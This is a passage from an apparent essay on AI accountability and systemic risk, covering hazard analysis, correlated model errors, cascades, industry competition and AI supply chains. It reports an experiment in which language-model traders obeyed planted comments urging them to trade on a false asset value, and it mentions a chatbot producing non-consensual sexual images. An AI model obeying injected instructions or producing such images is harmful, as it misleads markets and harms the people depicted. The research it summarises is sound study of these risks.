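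Prosecutors charged only the driver. Kroll and colleagues report that she faced a charge of negligent homicide and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB could not have corrected this imbalance, because it does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. Anyone suing the company would have had to establish its failings from other evidence. Whether others should have shared the blame is a question about how a system divides risk among the people in it.

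### Hazard analysis for AI

The Tempe software followed rules that engineers could read afterwards. Many newer AI systems are harder to analyse, because training shapes their behaviour and nobody writes it down as a requirement. Dobbe points out that training can make bad outputs less likely but can't rule them out. He concludes that designers should expect the model to fail and put safeguards around it. He also takes three principles from Leveson for supporting human operators, none of which Uber's test car met: give operators more than one way to keep the system safe, let them act in small steps with time to see the effect, and make mistakes visible while there is still time to reverse them.

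Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA works for learned models. They chose three systems: a Dutch tool that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The lead author met the sepsis tool's developer and worked from a published paper. For the insulin program, she met two researchers every month for eight months, and for the image generators, she conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. She then applied STPA's four steps to each system and checked the hazards she identified against the literature and with experts.

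The steps transferred with some adaptation. The researchers had to widen the list of losses to include harms such as lost privacy, and drew the boundaries around the work of building and using a system, since developers control their data and design choices but not what a model learns. In the sepsis case, they identified the hazard that a clinician misreads an alert, or trusts it too much, and misdiagnoses a baby. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable and miss this hazard. They also found that the tool's place in the diagram depends on hospital policy. Doctors are in control if they may ignore an alert, but the tool in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it. It would then be unfair to hold a doctor accountable for a decision the hospital didn't let her make.

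Older uses of STPA dealt with machines whose abilities stay the same. A developer can retrain or update an AI model faster than a hospital can adjust its safeguards, a kind of scenario that was largely new to the method.

The study shows that STPA can identify plausible hazards for AI, but not whether the method makes AI safer. The researchers judged the method's benefits by reflecting on their own analyses and did not follow the systems to see which hazards occurred.

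De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, applied the method at a public authority. Some Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use, so that citizens can check on them. From the 18 algorithms in an unnamed city's register, the researchers chose Avola, a program that applies the rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. Eight people took part: four from the city, two from the office of the municipal ombudsman, who handles citizens' complaints, and two from civil society groups. Six corrected and extended a draft map of the system, and the researchers then used the maps for a full STPA.

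They traced how one mistake could pass through every safeguard. Suppose a citizen's data are out of date, and Avola wrongly advises against paying her benefits. According to the register, a caseworker makes the final decision. But a caseworker who disagrees with Avola may have to write a justification, which quality-control staff may check, so he has reasons to accept its advice. If the citizen complains, the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for her case. The city did not track error rates, so staff might never notice that many people had the same problem, and the developer would never hear of it. The ombudsman could ask how the city had tested the program, but the documents described the tests too vaguely to help. A civil society group that went to court would lack evidence for the same reason.

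The register mentioned the city's assessment of the program's effect on fundamental rights but did not publish it. When asked how the city measured errors, the person who completed the assessment answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Nobody had collected the figures that a court or an ombudsman would need.

The chain of failures is hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that the city had violated anyone's rights. The study covered one program and had eight participants, so it supports few conclusions about public algorithms in general. Still, it usefully shows that a register can list every safeguard while leaving outsiders unable to tell whether any of them works.

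### Lessons from older disasters

The assessment form in the Dutch city is a small example of how organisations lose feedback. Kroll and colleagues collect larger examples from disasters in many industries and draw six lessons for AI. Organisations underestimate risk, reward people for taking it, are always in a rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe parts make a safe system, and they push responsibility down to operators who can't exercise it. Most of these lessons describe an organisation that lacks something a controller needs.

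At Chernobyl, production competed with safety. The operators delayed a planned safety test for many hours so that the reactor could keep supplying nearby factories at the end of a quarter. The delay created a dangerous condition that the late shift did not recognise. Boeing had a false model of a new subsystem in its 737 MAX. It argued to regulators that the subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing had not told pilots about. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept this feedback from affecting the decision.

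An internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. An AI company could similarly replace a safety test that its AI model keeps failing.

Kroll and colleagues are cautious about remedies. Appointing an official critic often achieves little, because experiments suggest that people discount dissent when they know it is a formality. Paperwork helps only if somebody uses it to make decisions. They are more hopeful about a practice that large internet companies follow to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much disruption they will tolerate, and once a service exceeds that limit, engineers may delay new features. Senior managers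 can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and leads to a formal review. The commitment works because managers make it before they know which product it will delay. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for safety incidents, but Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that internet companies have a commercial interest in avoiding downtime. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they think outsiders such as regulators have to apply the pressure.

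Their evidence has a weakness common to most research of this kind, because they chose cases that ended in disaster and then looked for the habits that preceded it. They also say that the same habits are widespread in the technology industry, where most products do not cause disasters. Knowing how dangerous a permanent rush is would require comparing hurried organisations that had accidents with hurried ones that did not. The lessons are good reasons to investigate a company, but they don't establish that it will have an accident.

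### How much the method can support

The results of an STPA depend heavily on where analysts draw the boundary of the control structure. In Tempe, the median had an X-shaped brick area that looked like a footpath, next to signs telling pedestrians not to cross. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks. An analyst who included the city in the control structure would list its paving as an unsafe control action, but the NTSB did not mention the city in its statement of probable cause. An STPA does not examine the decisions of anyone outside the boundary, so a company that commissions its own analysis will be tempted to leave its executives out.

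Rismani and colleagues concede that analysts' values shape the result, and suggest that several different people do the analysis and compare their lists. The Dutch study supports this advice, since each group changed the diagram differently. City staff added the politicians who had commissioned the program, while civil society groups added courts and other channels for complaints. The ombudsman's staff added least, because they doubted that a diagram was the right tool. One of them noted that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" in the diagram. Rismani and colleagues also accept a version of this criticism, that arrows for control and feedback poorly represent people who decide things together or influence one another informally.

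These studies also provide little evidence that STPA outperforms the older methods. Rismani and colleagues did not run a fault tree analysis on the same three systems, so nobody knows what it would have missed. De Troya and colleagues compared their results only with the public register, which was not meant as a hazard analysis. In a fair trial, separate teams would analyze the same design using different methods, and researchers would later check each team's list of hazards against the accidents that occurred. Each team would need the same number of hours, because STPA demands time and expertise, and a team that spends months on any method will probably find more hazards than one that spends a week. For now, the case for STPA rests on the argument that methods for finding broken parts will tend to overlook accidents in which nothing breaks. The hospital and Tempe cases show that such accidents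 are possible.

Perrow's pessimism has long been in dispute. Some organisations run dangerous technology for decades without a major accident, and researchers who study these high-reliability organisations think they know why. Williams and Yampolskiy write that such organisations put safety first, train constantly (often in simulations), build in redundancy and encourage everyone to look for signs of trouble. These organisations also avoid Perrow's dilemma about central control. Staff on the spot make the urgent decisions, but the organisation has instilled the same goals and habits in all of them, so their decisions stay coordinated.

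Williams and Yampolskiy report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides by considering time. A well-run organisation can keep its technology safe for years, but meanwhile its staff find quicker ways of working, and their practice slowly departs from the written procedure. If an emergency then forces everyone to coordinate closely again, they may no longer be able to, and the kind of accident that Perrow described becomes possible. Shrivastava and colleagues add that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident would take longer to arrive than the system will be in use. This is a fair reply to Perrow, because no finite record of safety could refute his prediction. But research on high-reliability organisations has the opposite flaw to research on disasters, because it selects organisations for their success, and some may only have been lucky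 so far.

Whether good management can prevent catastrophic accidents affects who should be accountable, and for what. If a technology is bound to fail catastrophically whatever its operators do, the people who chose to build and permit it should answer for that choice, and punishing the operators would be unjust. If managers can prevent the accident, they should answer for each precaution they neglected. Uber's case is of the second kind, because the NTSB faulted the company for failing to assess known risks and to check that its drivers were watching the road.

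## What makes a risk systemic

The sepsis misses and the Tempe crash each involved one organisation, and they harmed people one at a time. Economists and legislators mostly use "systemic risk" for something larger, such as a banking crisis, but they disagree about what makes a risk systemic. The disagreement matters in practice because a law that imposes duties for systemic risks has to identify who creates those risks.

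### Definitions from finance

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, wrote that the term had no clear definition and proposed one that others have cited since. They define systemic risk as the probability that an entire system breaks down, rather than only some of its parts, as shown by most or all of the parts moving together. One bank collapsing because of fraud would not count. According to Limn's *systems at risk as risk to the system*, they had three routes to a breakdown in mind. A large shock can hit most of the economy almost at once, one institution's failure can bring down the next in a chain, or trouble can spread through weaker and more indirect connections.

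The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls this probably the best definition so far but objects that "breakdown" is vague. For example, it questions whether anyone can tell precisely if the run on Northern Rock, a British bank, put the financial system at risk of breaking down.

Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, looked beyond banks because companies increasingly raise money on markets without them. He explains systemic risk as a kind of tragedy of the commons, in which market participants have too little reason to limit their own risk-taking to protect others unless regulation intervenes. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, credit him with a definition in which one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. This definition describes contagion well, but it leaves out a shock that hits every bank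 separately at the same time.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU set up after the 2008 financial crisis, defines systemic risk as any risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the wider economy. The disruption can arise through any mechanism. A failure that paralysed hospitals or an election would fall outside this definition unless it also disrupted finance.

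### Structural risk

People who work on AI policy often sort risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out "structural" harms, which arise from the incentives and circumstances that shape people's choices. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to start the war and widen it. AI might have a similar effect if it made an enemy's nuclear missiles easier to locate, because a state that feared losing its missiles would have a reason to escalate first.

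To decide whether a structural analysis is useful, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how much lower the risk would be if one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer can prevent many accidents. In other situations the risk would stay about the same, because somebody else would have done much the same thing. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off.

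Incentives can also help cause what looks like a plain accident. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering whether to cut the self-driving unit.

For this reason, Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats "structural" as a perspective on any risk, not as a category alongside accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk from AI is structural. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) does use categories, including harmful feedback loops between technology and society.

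A structural perspective includes harms that involve no breakdown, such as a gradual loss of privacy. But it also includes harms of any size. If a tight budget led one hospital's managers to cut nursing rounds, that pressure would be as structural as an arms race, though few people would call it systemic.

### Two European laws

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and its rules on systemic risk apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law gives no definition. Instead it lists four kinds of risk that these companies must assess:

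- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors.

Hacker and colleagues report two common criticisms of the list. The first is that because the list is open, its meaning depends on political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. The second is that it doesn't specify which system a company should examine, such as the whole platform or only the algorithm that recommends posts. The list covers many harms unrelated to a collapse, but it leaves out everything that happens outside very large platforms.

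The AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65), but only for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The risk must be specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on a model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Developers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties to manage it.

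Which risks count as systemic depends on how the word "specific" is read. If it means that only the most advanced models pose a given kind of risk, almost nothing qualifies, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it means only that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, ordinary text generation qualifies, along with the false statements it produces. Hacker and colleagues prefer this wider reading but conclude that a third one prevails, under which a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. They cite Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, which describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities.

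Oddly, this reading means that a serious risk isn't systemic if it is about the same in old and new models or, on the face of it, if it shrinks as models improve. One study that Hacker and colleagues cite found false or invented material in 40% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. A falling rate is hard to reconcile with the definition, even if many more people now rely on what the models write. Theodoros Karathanasis, in a paper summarised in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, asks whether developers will exploit such ambiguities by arguing that a risk is significant but not "systemic".

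The Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, reduces the uncertainty by naming four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Large-scale discrimination is not among them, although developers are supposed to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

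### An alternative, and a defence of the AI Act

Hacker and colleagues compared definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and drew four criteria from them. The criteria are how large and widespread the damage would be, whether the harm to a group or institution would exceed the sum of the individual harms, whether the damage might be irreversible, and whether the connections are too complex for anyone to fully predict or contain it. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. This seriously harmed him, but by these criteria it may not be a systemic risk if such cases remain exceptional. If false statements became so common that people lost trust in news and court evidence, the harm would be collective and hard to reverse.

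They also distinguish four levels at which such harm can arise. A single model can fail everywhere people use it. Several models can fail together because developers trained them on similar data. A platform can spread a model's output, as happened on the social network X when the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent. An institution can build a model into its decisions, as when police use predictions based on biased records to decide where to send officers.

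The criteria have no thresholds and exclude little. Hacker and colleagues apply them to three contested examples (discrimination, false statements and damage to the climate), and all three qualify. The climate example fits awkwardly with their emphasis on interactions, because the emissions of one data centre mostly just add to those of another.

Their objection to the AI Act is stronger than their proposed alternative. The Act defines systemic risk by the capabilities of single models, whereas decades of research on finance traced it to interactions between institutions. A small model that many power stations and hospitals depend on could endanger far more people than an enormous one that hardly anybody uses, but only the enormous one would meet the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even if its risks and users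 haven't changed.

The best defence of the Act is that a regulator can measure a model's capability before anyone deploys it, and can know even earlier how much computation went into it. Nobody can measure how a model interacts with hospitals and banks until they use it, and by then it may be too late to withdraw it, especially if anyone can download it. The DSA's test has this weakness, since a platform reaches 45 million users only after it has become influential.

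Hacker and colleagues accept part of this defence. They think a legislature may limit its strictest duties to models above some threshold of computation, test results or company size, to spare small firms and concentrate enforcement where the risk is most likely. But they object to making that threshold part of the definition of "systemic risk", because this implies that models below it can't pose one. That seems right, and the Act would lose none of its practical advantages by separating the two. A threshold would still need regular revision, because developers have found ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation.

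The table applies five of these approaches to three cases, and extends Kaufman and Scott's definition from banks to hospitals.

| Approach | One hospital's nurses and tool miss 80 patients | A tool that most hospitals share fails everywhere on one day | A model helps an amateur to start a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kaufman and Scott** | No | Yes | Yes, if most of the system breaks down |
| **European Systemic Risk Board** | No | Only if finance suffers | Only if finance suffers |
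| **Structural perspective** | Relevant if budgets forced the cut in rounds | Relevant if price drove hospitals to one vendor | Relevant if rivalry hurried the release |
| **DSA** | No | No | Only if a very large platform spreads the instructions |
| **AI Act, Article 3(65)** | No | No, because the tool is not a general-purpose model | Yes |

The sharpest disagreement is about the shared tool. The tool is not advanced, and the danger comes entirely from the number of hospitals that rely on it.

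### Common dependence

If 20 hospitals each use a tool that fails on 1% of days, the expected number of failures is 0.2 a day, whether the tools are unrelated or all depend on one model. If the failures are independent, ten or more tools fail on the same day less than once in a trillion years. If all 20 tools share one model, they fail together about three or four times a year.

A patient in any one hospital faces the same 1% chance that the tool is down, whether or not the hospitals share it. Sharing also reduces the number of days with a failure somewhere, from 18% with independent tools to 1%. But a shared failure hits all 20 hospitals at once, so none can lend staff or take patients from a neighbour, as they could if only one hospital's tool had failed.

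Partial independence helps less than one might expect. If only a tenth of each tool's failures come from a shared model, all 20 still fail together on one day in 1,000. That is hundreds of billions of times as often as ten or more would fail together if the tools were fully independent. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes the same point about insurers, who may buy from several vendors without noticing that all of them built on the same underlying model. If that model misclassifies a threat of legal action as a lawsuit already filed, the error enters every insurer's calculations, and several may change their reserves or cover at the same time. But when the developer fixes the model, every insurer that adopts the new version benefits.

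*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that individual firms can't see a shared dependence or remove it through their own controls, so their reasonable decisions create a collective weakness. Britain's Financial Policy Committee has identified concentration among suppliers of models and infrastructure as one way AI could create systemic risk. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a related theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a scoring rule that looks best to each decision-maker can leave society worse off when everyone adopts it than independent evaluators with less consistent judgements would.

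Relying on one developer does not necessarily mean relying on one model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insuring AI agents, notes that developers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways. It adds that a shared risk can change even when nothing fails, because one new release can give agents new capabilities.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

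A group of hospitals might buy models from different companies so that they don't all depend on the same one. Recent measurements suggest that this helps only partly.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred language models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted only the questions both got wrong, so that two good models would not seem alike merely because both were right. On one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. On another, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

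In a simulated job market with real CVs, firms hiring for the same job each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of these rejections are not a concern, because firms with excellent judgement would also tend to reject the same unsuitable people.

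Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. But surprising outcomes make every sensible forecaster err in the same direction, so even models with nothing in common would show some correlation.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) made this kind of doubt a general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.) They reanalysed data from the same leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. Most of the excess agreement then shrank, and some became slightly negative. Models may therefore look alike simply because they all fail on hard questions.

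The method has to infer which questions are hard from the models' own answers. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the correlation between them disappeared too, because the method treated their shared mistakes as evidence that the questions were hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the models on that leaderboard are independent or too similar for the method to detect their correlation. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

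Why two models agree matters less to a hospital choosing a backup than this debate suggests. A second model that misses the same septic patients as the first is a poor backup, even if it misses them because they are hard to recognise. The reason matters more to someone who wants to know whether choosing different models would have helped.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a practical way to choose among models. For 38 models, they measured how much one model's answers help a computer compress another's, which indicates that the two produce text in similar ways. They then checked on ten separate sets of test questions how often each pair chose the same wrong answer, compared with how often other models did so on the same questions. On their scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1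 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, which is still above chance. Comparing the meaning of the answers instead made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139). The method may understate the problem because it counts agreement as chance if all 38 models lean towards the same wrong answer.

The consequences of agreement depend on whether the models are right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and isolated the part of each model's trades that was not a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If *N* traders each have stray behaviour of variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

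(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more traders join, because independent mistakes cancel out, but the second stays the same regardless of the number of traders. In the experiment, the second term was 0.010, about half of the 0.021 for a single model. The correlation was higher between more capable models, but whether models came from the same company made no significant difference.

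The researchers then let copies of one model trade in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The larger the models' share of the market, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. In a further test, every model received comments in each round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. The pricing error then grew with the models' share, reaching five to seven times the baseline in a market made up entirely of models. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured obedience, and each version was run only three times. Still, it illustrates why tests of single models can miss the danger, since the models' tendency to agree made prices more accurate when their information was good and less accurate when it was bad.

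### Cascades

Hospitals that depend on the same model can fail together without any contact with one another. In a cascade, by contrast, one system passes an error to the next. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to her company's mental-health chatbot. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and working late. An outside service analyses the messages and wrongly predicts a mental-health crisis, so the chatbot's server receives a plan for crisis intervention. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply to match the plan. Her passing remark about stress becomes a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

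Only one component made a clear mistake, and even its prediction might look reasonable to someone who saw only the messages it received. The later components did what they should do in a crisis. The error also looked more credible with each step, because a formal report carries more weight than a prediction. The error could spread further if, for example, an insurer's model later treated the report as evidence of illness.

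Neumann and Singh note that one component can also dampen or cancel the effect of another, so connected systems do not always produce a cascade. In their example, a phone call to the employee before anyone filed the report would probably have stopped it. It is hard to know where to put such a check because the company, the outside service and the developer of the language model each see and control only their own part. An auditor who examines them one at a time may therefore find nothing wrong.

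### Competition

Companies can also pressure one another to take risks, even if their systems never exchange data. This is the tragedy of the commons that Schwarcz describes. Suppose each of five AI companies can save $30 million by skipping a safety test. Each skipped test adds $50 million to the expected cost of accidents, which all five share equally because an accident anywhere drives customers away from the whole industry. A company that skips its test saves $30 million and bears only $10 million of the cost it adds, so it gains $20 million whatever the others do. If all five skip, each saves $30 million but bears $50 million, so each ends up $20 million worse off than if all had tested.

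Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed a safety commitment in a way that fits this pattern. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that is far ahead can pause for a while and still be first, but one without a lead would lose business while its rivals carried on, and the public might be little safer.

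In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing independent evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to a delay Meta had imposed on its own model, according to ETV Bharat (2026), in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

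The exchange fits the idea that competition discourages restraint, since the companies volunteered for the easier measure and left the harder one to a future agreement. It is weak evidence, though, because an executive who calls for coordination may win goodwill whether or not it ever happens. If Zuckerberg's account is accurate, Meta's delay is also evidence against the idea that no company can slow down alone.

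How much one company's restraint achieves depends on the kind of danger. In the example of the five companies, each company's test prevents $50 million of expected damage, even if the other four skip theirs. A company that skips its test does so to avoid the expense, even though the test would help. One company's restraint changes little, however, if five companies are about to release models with the same dangerous capability and any one release would be enough to cause the harm. A company in that situation has a better excuse for releasing its model. A company that blames competition should therefore have to explain which of the two situations it was in.

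Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that when restraint has to be collective, governments can often impose it within their own countries through regulation and liability. No such authority exists between countries, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as proof that rivals sometimes cooperate.

### Whether the vocabulary hides negligence

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) thinks most of the existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity or its prospects, is structural, like climate change. He argues that calling a disaster an "accident" absolves the people who researched, developed or deployed the technology, even though they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He also objects to "misuse", because hardly anybody wants to destroy the world,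 but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

Several researchers replied that "accident" has no such effect. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people get blamed for accidents all the time. President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island, for instance, assigned a great deal of blame. Rohin Shah wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he feared that without the word "structural", people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

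Replacing "accident" with a harsher word might not help either. Rob Bensinger objected to "recklessness", arguing that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless would decide the warning was about somebody else.

Shah's point is more serious for accountability, because a company has an obvious interest in describing its own decision as the result of market pressure. However, "structural" describes why people acted as they did but leaves open whether they were at fault. A commenter on Whittlestone's post offers a scale of fault from law, in descending order: intent, causing harm as a known side effect, recklessness (knowing that there is a chance of harm), negligence (not knowing when one should have), and accident (when nobody could have expected the person to know).

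An event with a structural cause can also be placed on this scale, at different points for different people. On Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, Uber's engineers turned off the brake because they felt pressure from competitors and from above. The engineers were reckless if they knew this made a fatal crash more likely, and negligent if they didn't know but should have. Their superiors' place on the scale depends on what they knew about the risks their staff were taking to impress them.

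## How risk is divided among design, deployment and use

To judge whether the vendor, the managers or the nurses were at fault for the 70 misses that nobody forecast, an inspector would have to find out what each knew and could have changed. Knowing who gained from the tool and who stood to lose would also help.

| | Decides | Knows | Can change | Gains | Stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
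| **Vendor** (design) | How to train and test the tool | Its accuracy in tests, but little about any one ward | The tool, for every hospital at once | Sales | Contracts, and damages if it is liable |
| **Managers** (deployment) | Whether to buy the tool, and how to staff the wards | Budgets and schedules, and the number of misses if someone counts them | Nursing rounds and training | Savings | Reputation, and damages if the hospital is liable |
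| **Nurses** (use) | What to do for each patient | The patients they see, but little about how the tool works | Their own attention, within the schedule | Perhaps an easier shift | Their jobs or licences |
| **Patients** | Almost nothing | Their own symptoms | Whether to ask for help | Earlier treatment, if the tool flags them | Their health or their lives |

Nobody in the table has everything needed to prevent a miss. The vendor can correct the tool but doesn't see the wards. The managers can restore the nursing rounds but may not know that the tool tends to miss hard cases, and cutting the rounds saves them money as long as nobody counts the misses. The nurses are closest to the problem, but each sees very little of it. If 200 nurses look after the hospital's 1,000 sepsis patients, each nurse is involved in one of the 80 misses about once every two and a half years, and she could easily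 put it down to bad luck.

Patients as a group gain from the tool, but it may help some at the expense of others, and none of them chose this arrangement.

Dividing the work this way gives hospitals a tool that few could build themselves, and a vendor that hears about an error from one hospital can correct it in all the others. The division becomes dangerous when one party can save money through a decision that harms people who can't see it or object to it.

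### AI supply chains

So far, the sepsis vendor has built the whole tool itself, but many AI products come from a supply chain of several firms. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts these firms by what they contribute. Infrastructure providers supply chips, data centres and cloud services. Data providers collect and label the material that models learn from, model providers train the models, and intermediaries adapt, monitor or connect them. User-facing companies sell the finished product. The sepsis vendor might rent a language model to read nurses' notes, buy labelled records from a second firm, run everything on a third firm's servers and pay an integrator to connect the tool to the hospital's database. A fault in any of these parts could make the tool miss patients with sepsis, yet the hospital may have a contract only with the vendor.

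Faults in AI models are harder to trace than faults in ordinary goods. A carmaker can often trace a cracked bolt to the factory that made it. Hopkins and colleagues point out that many different inputs can lead a model to the same output, so nobody can reliably work backwards from a wrong output to the data that caused it. One model's outputs may also become another's training data. Changing suppliers is difficult too, because a product built around the quirks of one model is expensive to move to another.

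Cobbe, Veale and Singh, in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), argue that several firms working together produce the outcome in an algorithmic supply chain, so responsibility for the system is spread among them. Each firm also has what the paper calls an accountability horizon, a point beyond which it can't see who supplies its suppliers or what its customers' customers are doing.

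Something similar happens between teams. In another 2023 study, Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they often didn't see the harms raised in ethical guidelines as theirs to address. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) describe this as a problem of modularity, in which people take responsibility for the component they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. Interviews with 27 people can't establish how common this attitude is, but the attitude would explain a forecast like the sepsis vendor's. If every engineer considers her job done once she has thoroughly tested her own module, nobody tests how the modules work together.

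Cen and colleagues also tried to map the relationships between organisations, starting from 36 large model developers. They searched Google month by month from November 2022 onwards for news of the developers' partnerships, investments and other deals. They then used a language model to extract the relationships described in more than 13,000 documents. After merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that rarely appeared, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links between them, counting each type of link between two organisations at most once a month.

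The best-connected 10% of companies held about 80% of the links between companies. Links were most concentrated in chips and computing power, followed by models. Chip and infrastructure suppliers such as TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, were furthest upstream, while American federal agencies and companies such as Uber were among the furthest downstream. Some links ran through an intermediary. ByteDance, for example, obtained OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

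The individual entries seem fairly reliable. The researchers checked 50 at random and found that 45 fully matched their sources, one had a wrong detail, and four had sources that nobody could check. The overall pattern is less certain. All 15 of the best-connected organisations were among the 36 the search started from, so the ranking partly reflects where the researchers looked. The study also counts links, and the count is a poor guide to how much money or dependence is involved.

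The researchers relied on public documents, which leave out private deals. This omission matters most to someone who has been harmed. A patient's lawyer might learn from such a map that the sepsis vendor rents its model from a larger firm, but not which of the two had promised to test the model on hard cases.

### Moving risk by contract

Private contracts determine many of those promises. A vendor may leave more of the risk with the hospital by declining to guarantee accurate outputs, requiring the hospital to check each one, and capping damages at the fees it received.

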